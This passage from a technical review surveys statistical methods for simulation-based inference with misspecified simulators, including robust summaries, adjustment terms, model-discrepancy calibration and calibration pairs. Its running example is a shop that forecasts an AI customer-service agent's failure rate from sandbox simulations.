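The main objection to this approach is that it can fail when the prior is wrong. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025) found this in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, which used two benchmarks to test methods that align simulated and real summaries. Alignment helped when the real data contained noise that the simulator lacked. But alignment suppresses data that conflict with the simulator, and those data may be the only evidence that the prior is wrong. Huang and colleagues had reported that their method was also robust to a wrong prior, but they had tested only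 one observed dataset, and Elsemüller and colleagues could not replicate the result.

For the shop, this is a serious weakness. Suppose its prior, based on last year's requests, puts the share of unusual requests close to 10%, but the real share has risen to 40%. The real summary will lie far outside the range of most simulations. A large λ would make the network less sensitive to this difference, and the forecast would move back towards 1 failure per 1,000.

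Another drawback is that the penalty includes the real data, so the shop would have to retrain the networks for each month's logs. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) leaves the trained inference network alone and changes only its input. An additional network learns what individual observations look like for each possible summary. When real data arrive, the method finds the summary whose predicted observations are closest to the real ones, as measured by maximum mean discrepancy, and passes it to the inference network. One strange observation among n can shift the average used in this discrepancy by only about 1/n, however extreme it is.

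Khoo and colleagues proved that a very small amount of contamination has a proportionally small effect on the posterior. The proof does not cover heavy contamination, and in one experiment the method performed worse when a large share of the data was corrupt. In an epidemic model where weekend reporting delays corrupted some observations, the method beat ordinary neural estimation but not a method that added noise to the simulations during training. In *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026) offer another reusable method that has a robustness proof and replaces the likelihood with a different loss function.

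The penalty may not even be the best way to fit the radio data. Li and Tang (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees*, used the same recordings with a less informative prior. They learned summaries without a robustness penalty, then used the network's posterior as the starting point for an ABC search with new simulations. The root mean squared error of the predicted average signal was 5.08 before the ABC search and 4.12 after it, against 6.48 for the method of Huang and colleagues. Li and Tang infer that summary networks work better on unfamiliar data than inference networks do. If so, part of the problem that the penalty addresses is extrapolation by the inference network, and further simulation can reduce it without discarding conflicting evidence. Their measure is again predictive fit, so it does not show whether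 the parameter estimates are accurate.

### Guarantees for the closest setting

Tomaselli and colleagues accept an incompatible simulator and construct confidence sets for the projection parameter, the setting at which the simulator comes closest to reality. The analyst first chooses a discrepancy d between the simulated distribution p_θ and the real distribution p. One choice is the Hellinger discrepancy, ∫(√p_θ − √p)², which is less sensitive to outliers than the KL divergence and remains efficient if the simulator is correct.

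The procedure splits the real data in two. The first half provides a preliminary estimate θ̂. On the second half, the analyst tests, for each candidate θ, the hypothesis

d(p_θ, p) ≤ d(p_θ̂, p),

and keeps every θ that the test does not reject. The projection parameter has the smallest discrepancy of all, so it always satisfies the hypothesis, and a 95% set will contain it about 95% of the time in large samples. This holds for independent observations even if no setting of the simulator is true.

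In a test with a misspecified normal model and 50 simulated datasets, the new sets contained their projection parameters at least 98% of the time. Ordinary likelihood-based sets contained the Hellinger projection parameter only 16% of the time. This comparison is somewhat unfair because likelihood-based sets target the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence, but it shows how much the choice of target matters. The new sets were about 6 to 11 times as wide as the likelihood-based sets.

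The guarantee doesn't cover the real share of unusual requests or the deployment failure rate. With both summaries, the closest share was 60% or 50%, depending on which distance measure was used. With enough data, a valid confidence set for either value would exclude the other and the 40% estimated from length alone.

Tomaselli and colleagues also propose enlarging the simulator until it can fit. Their exponential tilt multiplies the simulated distribution by an adjustable weight,

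p_θ,β(x) = p_θ(x) · exp(β·b(x)) / c(θ, β),

where b(x) is a list of features that the analyst selects, β is a list of unknown coefficients, and c makes the probabilities add up to one. For each θ, the analyst finds the β that best fits the real data. This needs no new simulator, because reweighting the existing runs has the same effect as sampling from the tilted distribution.

Suppose, as before, that customers complain in 10% of sandbox conversations and 20% of real ones. If b(x) is 1 for a conversation with a complaint and 0 otherwise, the best fit has exp(β) = 2.25, so each sandbox conversation with a complaint counts 2.25 times as much as one without. If the agent fails in 5.5 per 1,000 sandbox conversations with complaints and 0.5 per 1,000 without, this reweighting raises the forecast from 1 to 1.5 failures per 1,000 conversations.

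The resulting confidence sets for θ are valid only if the enlarged model is correct, which here means that complaints account for the whole mismatch. In Tomaselli and colleagues' demonstration, the tilted model recovered the true parameter well, but they had generated the data from almost the same tilted distribution. Reweighting also cannot correct for failures that never occur in the sandbox, because their rate stays at zero under any weights.

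### When robustness discards the failures

Robust summaries work well if the sandbox reproduces the failures correctly but has the wrong mix of requests. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the agent fails on 1% of unusual requests in both the sandbox and the real world, and that 40% of real requests are unusual. Real customers open with a short message 29% of the time, but simulated customers do so in 1% of routine requests and 3% of unusual ones.

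If the shop includes short openings as a summary for its 200 pilot conversations, synthetic likelihood estimates the share of unusual requests at about 66%, which gives a forecast of 6.6 failures per 1,000. This happens because no setting produces close to 29% short openings, but a higher share of unusual requests narrows the gap slightly. Without that summary, the estimate returns to 40% and the forecast to the correct 4. A better summary would be the share of requests for orders outside the refund policy, because the shop can read it from the order records and it does not depend on how customers write.

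Now suppose the real payment system times out in 0.5% of conversations, and the agent then issues the refund twice in 60% of those cases. This adds 3 failures per 1,000, for a total of about 7. The sandbox's payment tool never times out, so the sandbox produces no double refunds at any setting. If the pilot contains a double refund, the sandbox cannot reproduce that count, and a robust method will remove the count or reduce its influence. The shop will estimate the mix of requests correctly but forecast only 4 failures per 1,000, because the method removed or down-weighted the only evidence of the other 3.

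Huang and colleagues' learned summaries have the same problem. No simulated dataset contains a double refund, so including the count of double refunds in the summary would increase the penalty without improving the first term of the loss. Khoo and colleagues' method would treat the conversation with the double refund as contamination. The median, though useful for conversation lengths, doesn't help here either. If each conversation scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the median is 0 for any failure rate below 50%.

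Kelly and colleagues recommend distinguishing relevant from irrelevant misfit before choosing summaries. For the shop, short opening messages matter only if they affect how often the agent fails, whereas double refunds are among the failures it wants to count. The shop could leave double refunds out of the comparison and estimate their rate directly. But a pilot of 200 conversations has a 55% chance of containing none, and if it contains one, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate runs from 0.9 to 28 per 1,000.

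## Adjustment terms and what they absorb

Robust summaries deal with a sandbox's errors by leaving out the data that reveal them, which usually requires knowing which data those are. The alternative is to keep every summary and give each one an adjustment term, an unknown that represents the sandbox's error in that summary. In the earlier example, a sandbox with 30% unusual requests averaged 60 long conversations, while the real pilot had 80. An ordinary method can close this gap only by changing the sandbox's settings, but a method with adjustment terms can also attribute part of the gap to a fault in the sandbox.

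In their 2025 review, Kelly and colleagues write that the adjustment terms "absorb" the misspecification. This could mean that the terms protect the other estimates, show where the sandbox is wrong, or predict how wrong it will be elsewhere. Forecasting the deployment failure rate requires the last.

### From an inadequacy function to an unknown tolerance

The idea comes from engineering and physics, where simulators are often deterministic. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, treated a real measurement as the simulator's output at its best setting plus a discrepancy. In simplified form,

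y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + e,

where x is a known condition of the measurement, such as the value of the order a customer wants refunded, η is the simulator, e is measurement noise and δ is the model-inadequacy function. They gave δ a Gaussian process prior, which is a distribution over whole functions under which nearby values of x have similar discrepancies. The textbook chapter *Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity* calls this framework canonical. Its estimates of θ are less secure than its standing suggests, because a poor setting with a large δ can fit the data as well as a good setting with a small one. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) cites a proof by Tuo and Wu that the estimates can be unreasonable.

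Ratmann and colleagues applied the idea to ABC in 2009, while studying the evolution of protein networks. They treated the tolerance as an unknown instead of fixing it, with a separate error for each summary and an exponential prior that favours small errors. If the error for a summary remains large in the posterior, the simulator probably cannot reproduce that summary.

ABC arguably already contained an error model. Wilkinson showed in 2013 that rejection ABC gives the exact posterior if the real summaries equal simulated ones plus an error distributed uniformly within the tolerance. That error model is hard to justify on its merits, so replacing it with a more realistic one made sense. But ABC already struggles when there are many summaries, and adding an unknown for each one makes this worse.

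### Shifted means and inflated variances

Synthetic likelihood copes better with many summaries, and Frazier and Drovandi (2019), in *Robust Approximate Bayesian Inference with Synthetic Likelihood*, added adjustment terms to it. (The paper appeared in a journal in 2021.) Their mean adjustment changes the usual normal density, N(S(y); μ(θ), Σ(θ)), to

N(S(y); μ(θ) + σ(θ) ∘ Γ, Σ(θ)),

where Γ = (γ₁, …, γ_d) holds one adjustment term per summary, σ(θ) lists the simulated standard deviations, and ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each γ is therefore a shift measured in simulated standard deviations. With 30% unusual requests, the standard deviation was 6.5 conversations, so γ = 3.1 would close the gap between 60 and 80.

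With d summaries there are now more unknowns than data points, so the result depends heavily on the prior. Frazier and Drovandi use independent Laplace distributions,

π(γ) = exp(−|γ|/λ) / 2λ,

with λ = 0.5 as the default, which simplifies to exp(−2|γ|). This density has a sharp peak at zero, so most summaries should need little adjustment, but its tails are heavy enough to allow large shifts. It gives a 14% probability to shifts of more than one standard deviation and 0.25% to shifts of more than three.

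The other version leaves the means unchanged and multiplies the variance of summary j by 1 + γⱼ². Here γⱼ cannot be negative, and its default prior is exponential with a mean of 0.5. At γⱼ = 3, the variance is ten times as large, and the summary has much less influence on θ. In both versions, setting every γ to zero gives ordinary synthetic likelihood.

The sampling algorithm alternates between the adjustment terms and the settings:

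1. Choose starting values for θ and Γ, simulate m datasets at θ, and compute the mean and covariance of their summaries.
2. Keep those simulations fixed and redraw each γⱼ in turn, in proportion to the adjusted normal density times the prior of γⱼ. A slice sampler does this by drawing a random height under the curve and then a random point where the curve is above that height. It never rejects a draw and needs no new simulations.
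3. Propose a new setting θ*, simulate m datasets there, and compute the adjusted likelihood L* with the current Γ.
4. Move to θ* with probability min(1, R), where R = L*π(θ*)q(θ | θ*) / [Lπ(θ)q(θ* | θ)], L is the adjusted likelihood at the current setting and q is the distribution of proposals.
5. Return to step 2 and repeat many thousands of times.

The draws of θ form the posterior for the settings. The analyst plots the draws of each γ against its prior to see which summaries needed adjustment.

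The terms also solve a computational problem. If no setting can reproduce the real summaries, they always lie in the far tail of the simulated distribution. Likelihood estimates are very noisy there, so the ordinary sampler gets stuck. Frazier and Drovandi showed this by fitting a simulator that assumes a variance of 1 to data in which a fifth of the observations came from a wider distribution. When the data had a standard deviation of 2, the ordinary sampler accepted fewer than 1 in 10,000 proposals. The mean-adjusted sampler accepted more than 5% and took only about 40% longer to run.

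They proved that the adjustments do little harm if the simulator is compatible. As data accumulate, the posterior for θ concentrates on the true value, as it would without the adjustments, and the posterior for each γ converges to its prior. A wide posterior for γ therefore suggests a problem only if it differs from the prior. They left the theory for incompatible simulators, the case that matters most here, to future work.

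### What changes in the moving-average example

In the moving-average example, ordinary synthetic likelihood favoured values of θ far from the sensible answer of 0, because the simulator could not match the very low variance of the real data. Frazier and Drovandi repeated the experiment on 50 datasets, using as summaries the variance and the autocovariances of values one and two steps apart.

| Method | Root mean squared error of θ | Average width of 95% interval |
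|---|---|---|
| Ordinary synthetic likelihood | 0.306 | not meaningful (two peaks) |
| Shifted means | 0.076 | 0.98 |
| Inflated variances | 0.006 | 0.54 |

Both adjusted posteriors concentrated around 0. The adjustment term for the variance moved well away from its prior, while the terms for the two autocovariances stayed close to theirs. The method therefore identified the faulty summary without the user having to specify it, which is its main advantage over dropping a summary by hand. All the intervals contained 0, but they were too wide. With shifted means, they covered about half of the possible range from −1 to 1.

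The estimates improve because the adjustment terms reduce the penalty for a large mismatch. Under a normal density, the penalty grows with the square of the mismatch, so small differences in the simulator's scatter can decide the result. With Laplace adjustments, the penalty grows only linearly once the mismatch is large. In the earlier calculation with two summaries, θ = ±1 was about 45 times as likely as θ = 0. Averaging over the shifts under the default prior makes θ = 0 about twice as likely as θ = ±1.

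### Neural versions

Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, place the error between the simulator and the data. They assume that the simulator produced some summaries x, which nobody observed, and that an error then turned x into the real summaries y. For each summary, a hidden switch z determines the kind of error:

- if z = 0, y is normal around x with a standard deviation of 0.01 (the "spike");
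- if z = 1, y follows a Cauchy distribution around x with a scale of 0.25 (the "slab"), which is much wider and has very heavy tails.

The units are standard deviations of the simulated summaries, and each switch has a prior probability of 0.5 of being on. The posterior probability that z = 1 is the probability that the simulator gets this summary wrong. If the rest of the data fixed x exactly, a perfect match between x and y would lower this probability to 3%, a gap of 0.03 would raise it to 74%, and a gap of 0.05 would raise it to more than 99.9%.

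The method trains two networks on simulated data. The first is the usual network for neural posterior estimation, and the second learns which combinations of summaries the simulator tends to produce. A Markov chain then samples plausible values of x, given y and the error model, a step Ward and colleagues call "denoising". The analyst feeds each denoised x to the first network and pools the resulting posteriors, so that network mostly receives inputs like those it was trained on.

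Ward and colleagues tested this on four tasks, with 1,000 simulated observations for each. In one, they used an epidemic simulator with no reporting delays, but moved 5% of weekend infections in the data to the following Monday. The method flagged the day-to-day autocorrelation as wrong and accepted most of the other summaries. Its posterior was also much narrower than that of the ordinary method, so it was not simply adding uncertainty. In a tumour model, they deleted cancer cells near the centres of tumours to imitate dead tissue, and the method flagged the number of cancer cells. But when they added noise to all ten summaries of a simple normal model, the method gave little indication of which were wrong, because the spike and slab assume that some summaries are almost exactly right and none were.

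Kelly, Nott and colleagues (2023), in *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference*, instead adapt the method of Frazier and Drovandi. A network q learns the likelihood of the summaries, and the sampler evaluates it at shifted data:

π(θ, Γ | S(y)) ∝ q(S(y) − Γ | θ) π(θ) π(Γ).

After each round of training, the method runs new simulations at settings drawn from the current posterior, which improves the network where accuracy matters most. The prior on each γ is again a Laplace distribution, but after the first round its scale is 0.3 times the distance between the real summary and the simulated average, measured in standard deviations. A summary 10 standard deviations away therefore gets a scale of 3. Kelly and colleagues introduced this rule because a fixed scale of 1 sometimes missed severe errors. Under this rule, the data influence both the prior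 and the likelihood, and the method more readily attributes a summary to simulator error the further it is from the simulated average.

On one moving-average dataset, this method put θ near 0 and flagged the variance, as synthetic likelihood with adjustments had. It took 20 minutes, compared with 10 for the ordinary neural method. It also handled an extreme outlier on which the method of Ward and colleagues failed, but its posteriors were still overconfident in two of the four simulated examples.

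Adjustment terms have since been used again in ABC. *Robustifying Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2025) finds that a spike-and-slab prior concentrates the posterior more tightly around the pseudo-true value than a Laplace prior does.

### Three summaries, one of them far off

A small example shows how the adjustments work and why they can be dangerous. Suppose all values of θ are equally likely beforehand, and three independent summaries, each estimating θ with variance 1, have observed values of 0.1, −0.2 and 6. The ordinary estimate is their average, 1.97, which is far from all three.

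Now give each summary a shift γ with prior exp(−2|γ|). The most probable combination of θ and the shifts minimises

Σᵢ [½(sᵢ − θ − γᵢ)² + 2|γᵢ|].

For a summary with residual r = s − θ, the best shift is zero if |r| ≤ 2. Otherwise, it is the amount by which r exceeds 2 in size, with the sign of r. Substituting this back in leaves a penalty of ½r² for small residuals and 2|r| − 2 for large ones. This is the loss function that the statistician Peter Huber introduced for robust estimation in 1964. Each summary affects θ in proportion to its residual, up to a limit of 2. At the minimum, these effects balance:

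(0.1 − θ) + (−0.2 − θ) + 2 = 0,

so θ = 0.95, γ₃ = 3.05, and the other two shifts are zero. If the third summary were 60 instead of 6, θ would still be 0.95 and γ₃ would be 57.05.

The protection is only partial, since the two summaries that agree would give θ = −0.05 on their own. It is weaker still in the full posterior, which averages over the possible shifts instead of choosing the best ones and peaks at about θ = 1.34. Inflating the variances works better here. The most probable combination has θ = 0.50, with the variance of the third summary about five times as large as before. If that summary were 60, θ would fall to 0.16, because this method reduces the influence of an observation as it becomes more extreme.

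These results depend on the shape of the prior. If every shift had the same normal prior, the estimate of θ would remain 1.97 however wide the prior was, because all three summaries would lose the same amount of influence. The Laplace prior favours one large error over several moderate ones. This is an assumption about how sandboxes fail, and it cannot be tested with the three numbers alone.

Suppose θ measures how often the shop's agent fails, with 0 as the normal level. The first two summaries come from the tone and length of pilot conversations, and the third comes from wrong refunds in the payment records. The payment records indicate a serious problem, but the adjustment discounts this evidence and gives an estimate of 0.95, close to normal.

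The calculation would be the same if a logging fault had produced the 6, and in that case the adjustment would have been useful. The shop can find out which it was only by investigating the payment records. The warning is still visible in γ₃, but a shop that forecasts failures from θ alone will not see it. Adding the shift back gives θ + γ₃ = 4.00 as the expected value of the third summary, which is still 2 below the observed value because of the prior. If the shop trusts the payment records, it would do better to use them directly.

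### Protecting, locating and predicting

Adjustment terms are best at protecting other estimates. In tests where the true or pseudo-true value of θ was known, the terms usually moved the posterior towards it. This requires enough sound summaries to determine θ without the faulty one. But as with robust summaries, the forecast still omits failures that the sandbox never simulates, even when the estimate of θ improves.

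Adjustment terms can often locate the mismatch too. Frazier and Drovandi fitted a model of toad movements to GPS records of 66 toads, using 48 summaries. The largest adjustment was to the number of times toads returned to the same refuge after one day. The fitted model predicted between 262 and 346 returns, and the real number was 234. The neural method of Kelly and colleagues identified the same summary. A biologist can act on this result but would still have to find the cause. In the epidemic example, the method identified the autocorrelation, but someone would still have to think of weekend reporting as the cause.

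This kind of detection works somewhat like a majority vote. In the three-summary example, the method identifies the third summary as wrong because the other two agree. With only two summaries, at 0 and 6, every θ from 2 to 4 would be equally probable at the best shifts, and nothing would show which summary was wrong. Ward and colleagues describe such cases as indeterminate, though their method can still reveal the conflict by giving a low probability that both summaries are right. If the same fault in the simulated customers affects several summaries, the method may flag the one accurate summary that disagrees with them. The shop has dozens of possible summaries of how customers write and very few of how often the agent fails, so if these conflict, the method is likely to flag the failure count.

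Failure counts also cause false alarms. Frazier and Drovandi warn that their adjustment terms may respond to a summary with a heavy-tailed distribution even when the simulator is correct. If the agent fails in 1 of 1,000 conversations, a pilot of 200 averages 0.2 failures, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Two failures would be four standard deviations above the average. The probability of two or more failures is roughly 1 in 30,000 under the normal approximation, but it is actually 1.8%. An adjustment term would absorb much of the excess even if the sandbox were perfect.

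Events that never occur in the sandbox are an even bigger problem. Frazier and Drovandi measure each γ in simulated standard deviations. If the sandbox never produces a double refund, the simulated standard deviation for double refunds is zero, so no value of γ can shift the mean or widen the distribution.

None of these summary-level methods predicts the size of an unmeasured mismatch. Each γ describes one summary of one dataset. If the shop did not record a summary, the data give no direct information about its γ, and under independent priors the posterior for that γ equals its prior. The default Laplace prior gives an expected correction of zero and a 95% range of plus or minus 1.5 simulated standard deviations. In the published tests, Frazier and Drovandi, Ward and colleagues, and Kelly and colleagues used toy models and problems involving toads, cells and epidemics. They checked whether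 θ was accurate or whether the fitted simulator reproduced the data used to fit it, but not whether a γ estimated from one dataset would correct the next.

Kennedy and O'Hagan's δ(x) can make such predictions because it links the discrepancies at different values of x. Suppose the shop finds that the sandbox understates the complaint rate by 3 percentage points for £50 orders. The shop's prior for the discrepancy has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, and the correlation between the discrepancies at two order values d pounds apart is exp(−d²/(2 × 50²)). Ignoring measurement noise, the predicted discrepancy for £100 orders is 1.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.6. For £200 orders it is 0.03 points, with a standard deviation of 2.0, which is almost identical to the prior. Even the prediction for £100 orders depends on the assumed correlation, which the shop cannot check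 by measuring at a single order value.

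## Why a failure rate and an adjustment term can be impossible to separate

The shop could check the correlation it had assumed by measuring the discrepancy at several order values. But this would not solve the more basic problem that real data show only the sum of the sandbox's prediction and the adjustment. Many different splits between the two give the same sum, and a failure forecast usually depends on the split.

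### One equation with two unknowns

In the pilot, 40% of conversations were long. In the sandbox, that share always equals the share of unusual requests, but some real routine requests may run long too. The 40% is therefore the share of unusual requests plus an error of unknown size. Suppose the shop's best guess before the pilot was that 20% of requests are unusual. Let θ be the amount by which the true share exceeds 20%, S the amount by which the share of long conversations exceeds 20%, and γ the sandbox's error, all in units of 10 percentage points. Then

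S = θ + γ,

and the pilot gives S = 2. With the agent failing on 1% of unusual requests, as before, the forecast is 2 + θ failures per 1,000 requests.

The argument that the shop cannot learn θ from S has four steps:

1. The real data depend on θ and γ only through their sum.
2. For any value of θ, setting γ = S − θ gives the same sum.
3. All these splits therefore have the same likelihood. A pilot with 40% long conversations is equally probable under θ = 2 and γ = 0, under θ = 1 and γ = 1, and under θ = 0 and γ = 2.
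4. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the splits keep the relative probabilities that the prior gave them.

More data of the same kind make S more precise but have no effect on the split. Suppose the priors are θ ~ N(0, 1) and γ ~ N(0, 0.25), where the second number is the variance, and the shop knows exactly that S = 2. Then

E[θ | S] = 2 · 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6 and Var[θ | S] = (1 · 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.2.

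Each unknown receives a share of the sum S in proportion to its prior variance. The forecast for θ is 3.6 failures per 1,000, and the remaining 0.4 of the sum goes to γ. The standard deviation of θ is 0.45, which gives a 95% credible interval from 2.7 to 4.5.

A real pilot measures S with some noise. If each observation has a noise variance of 1 and the observations average 2, the standard deviation of θ is 0.75 after one observation, 0.51 after 10, 0.454 after 100 and 0.447 with unlimited data. The estimate of θ approaches 1.6 as data accumulate, whether or not 1.6 is correct.

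The shop can change the answer by changing its prior for γ, although the data remain the same:

| Prior standard deviation of γ | Estimate of θ | Forecast per 1,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 4.0 | 3.8 to 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 2.7 to 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 to 4.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 to 4.2 |

Trusting the sandbox less lowers the forecast here, because it moves the estimate back towards the shop's original guess of 2 per 1,000. A wide prior for the adjustment can hide a real increase in failures, even though it may look cautious.

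Different kinds of data can help if their errors are independent. If the shop had ten summaries, each equal to θ plus its own independent error with variance 0.25, the standard deviation of θ would fall from 0.45 to 0.16. It would stay at 0.45 if a single fault in the simulated customers shifted all ten summaries by the same amount.

### The same problem in physical models

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, studied the problem with a very simple simulator. A machine turns effort x into work y, and the simulator assumes y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency before any losses. The real machine loses some work to friction, so its output is

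ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

The true value of β is 0.65, the slope of this curve at zero effort. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016), a set of slides for a talk on the paper, gives the estimates from an analysis that ignores friction. With 91 observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate was 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, more than six standard deviations below the true value. With unlimited data, the estimate would be 0.565 with no uncertainty. The estimate also depends on the range of efforts tested, and would be 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2 and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6.

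Adding a discrepancy δ(x) with a Gaussian process prior made the posterior for β much wider, and more data no longer made it worse, but it still missed 0.65. For any β, the discrepancy δ(x) = ζ(x) − βx reproduces the real machine perfectly, so the data cannot distinguish between values of β. Predictions improved within the range of the data. At an effort of 1.5, they were accurate and became more precise with more observations. Further observations between 0 and 4 did not improve predictions at an effort of 6.

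Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true β only after giving the discrepancy δ a realistic prior. They assumed that δ and its slope are zero at zero effort, and that δ becomes more negative as effort increases. They write that the confounding "will only be resolved with meaningful priors". An engineer who understands friction can supply such a prior, but a developer rarely knows as much about how simulated customers differ from real ones.

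Knowing the true parameter value may not be enough to make an accurate forecast. At an effort of 6, the real machine does 3.0 units of work. The model predicts 3.9 with the true value of β, 0.65, and 3.4 with the biased estimate, 0.565. The biased estimate gives a closer prediction because it partly accounts for friction. To forecast under new conditions, the analyst needs both β and the discrepancy under those conditions.

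One response is to define what to attribute to the parameter and what to the discrepancy. *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models* (Plumlee, 2017) requires the discrepancy to be orthogonal to the simulator's gradient, so it cannot imitate a small change in the parameter. For the machine, this condition is ∫ δ(x)·x dx = 0. The same condition defines the least-squares fit, so for efforts up to 4 the method would target 0.565 instead of 0.65. In the shop's equation, it would force γ to be zero, giving a forecast of 4 per 1,000. The parameter now has a clear meaning, but it is the best-fitting, or pseudo-true, value, which may differ from the true value.

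Another response is to train a neural network on many possible discrepancies. *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration* (2026) describes a network trained on simulations with artificial errors, which are drawn from Gaussian processes with varied settings. The network can learn which features of the data remain reliable despite such errors. But the choice of artificial errors is a prior, and the training does not protect against a real error that looks like a change in the parameter.

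### A sandbox that fits perfectly and is still wrong

The error in the friction example is detectable, since with enough data the analyst would see that the real curve bends. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the differences between model and data form a smooth or correlated pattern, but a simulator can be wrong without producing such a pattern.

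Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, give a minimal example, adapted from Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration*. Real observations follow N(θ\*, σ²), where θ\* is the true value of a physical quantity. The simulator adds a fixed offset λ, so its output follows N(θ + λ, σ²). At θ = θ\* − λ, the simulator reproduces the real distribution exactly. With a normal prior of mean θ₀ and variance σ₀², the posterior mean after n observations is

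μₙ = [θ₀/σ₀² + Σᵢ(yᵢ − λ)/σ²] / [1/σ₀² + n/σ²],

which approaches θ\* − λ as n grows. The fit is perfect and the error never shrinks.

The shop could easily be in this position. Suppose 30% of real requests are unusual and all of them lead to long conversations, as do one in seven routine requests. Long conversations then make up 40% of the total, which a sandbox with 40% unusual requests matches exactly. After 20,000 conversations, ordinary inference would put the share of unusual requests between 39.3% and 40.7%. The shop would forecast 4 failures per 1,000, but the actual rate would be 3. The forecast could also be too low. If half of real requests were unusual, a fifth of those led to short conversations, and all routine conversations were short, the logs would look the same but the actual rate would be 5 per 1,000.

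Because the sandbox is compatible with this summary, none of the checks for a wrong simulator would detect either error from it. In robust synthetic likelihood, the adjustment term would stay close to its prior, which an analyst would normally take as a sign that the sandbox is sound. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) recommends exposing such errors by validating on data far from the calibration data and as close as possible to the intended use.

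Wehenkel and colleagues therefore replace the usual definition of misspecification. They call a simulator misspecified if, even with the correct prior, its posterior p(θ | x) differs from the real one, p\*(θ | x), for some observations. This definition covers the offset simulator, but applying it requires real observations with known values of θ.

### Breaking the tie with calibration pairs

A calibration pair supplies that. If staff read the pilot conversations and find that 30% of the requests were unusual, the shop knows both θ = 1 and S = 2, so γ = 1. If 50% of conversations are long next month and the sandbox's error has not changed, the shop can infer that 40% of requests are unusual.

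With images, transcripts or time series, the error is rarely one constant. Wehenkel and colleagues developed RoPE (robust posterior estimation) for such data. It assumes that the analyst has many real observations, each with its own unknown θ, and a few calibration pairs. It works as follows:

1. Train a summary network and a posterior network on simulations, as in neural posterior estimation.
2. For each calibration pair, run the simulator at the known θ. Then retrain a copy of the summary network so that it gives the real observation the same summary as the simulated ones.
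3. Match the remaining real observations to new simulations by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to pair off two collections.
4. For each real observation, average the posteriors of the simulations matched to it, weighted by the strength of each match.

The cost Cᵢⱼ of matching real observation i to simulation j is the squared distance between their summaries. If Pᵢⱼ is the weight on that match, the basic method minimises

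Σᵢⱼ PᵢⱼCᵢⱼ + ν Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ,

subject to every real observation and every simulation receiving its full share of weight. A larger ν spreads each observation over more simulations and moves the posterior towards the prior. Wehenkel and colleagues used ν = 0.5 throughout their main tests.

Optimal transport can sometimes find an offset without any pairs. Suppose three shops use the same agent, and their logs contain 30%, 40% and 60% long conversations. The true shares of unusual requests are 20%, 30% and 50%, and the sandbox has run at those three settings. Matching the logs to the simulations in order gives a total squared distance of 300, and every other one-to-one matching gives at least 500. The matching with the smallest distance therefore identifies the true share for all three shops.

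The information comes from the prior, which set the shares across the three shops at 20%, 30% and 50%. If the true shares were 30%, 40% and 60%, the sandbox would have no error, and the same matching would introduce an error. RoPE has a variant for analysts who doubt their prior, which can leave some simulations unmatched.

### What happens as the number of pairs grows

Wehenkel and colleagues tested RoPE on four synthetic tasks and two with real equipment. One of the real tasks was to infer the colour of a lamp and the effect of two polarising filters from camera images taken in a tunnel. The other was to infer the angle of a hatch in a wind tunnel from pressure readings. RoPE was the only method that consistently gave informative posteriors without overconfidence, even with very few pairs.

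As the number of pairs grew, a neural network trained on the pairs alone matched or outperformed RoPE on most tasks, although it tended to be overconfident. The simulator is therefore most useful when real data are scarce. On the images, RoPE remained the best method even with more than 1,000 pairs. On the epidemic task with delayed weekend reports, ordinary neural posterior estimation did best because the mismatch was too mild to need correction.

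Without the pairs, transport performed about as well as full RoPE on three tasks, but much worse on the images and on a pendulum whose simulator omitted friction. The prior was correct in all these experiments, which favours transport.

RoPE needs a whole batch of real observations at once, and its result for one observation can depend on the others in the batch. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (Senouf, Wehenkel and colleagues, 2025) removed this limitation with a method called FRISBI. It trains the summary network jointly on the calibration pairs and unlabelled real observations, then trains another network to output the posterior for a single new observation. It also drops the requirement to use every simulation equally, so each real observation can match the simulations nearest to it. In the three-shop example, the log with 30% long conversations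 would match a simulation with 30% unusual requests, and only calibration pairs could correct the error.

With 10 to 1,000 pairs, FRISBI consistently gave the true values more probability than RoPE did when processing one test case at a time. With larger calibration sets, FRISBI matched or beat RoPE even when RoPE had the whole test batch. A method that aligned real and simulated summaries without any pairs failed completely when the mismatch was large. Senouf and colleagues also estimated heart rate and the volume of blood pumped per minute from hospital blood-pressure recordings. With 200 pairs, FRISBI clearly outperformed the alternatives, though it was slightly overconfident. The labels in this test were noisy measurements, as real failure rates would be.

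Both methods assume that once the simulated observation x is known, the real observation y contains no further information about θ (y ⊥ θ | x). This lets them learn from few pairs, because they only have to translate real observations into simulated ones. The assumption fails if the simulator leaves out a parameter that affects the real data. For example, the sandbox's payment tool never times out, so simulated conversations contain no information about the rate of timeouts. Real logs with double refunds do contain that information, but translating them into simulated logs removes it.

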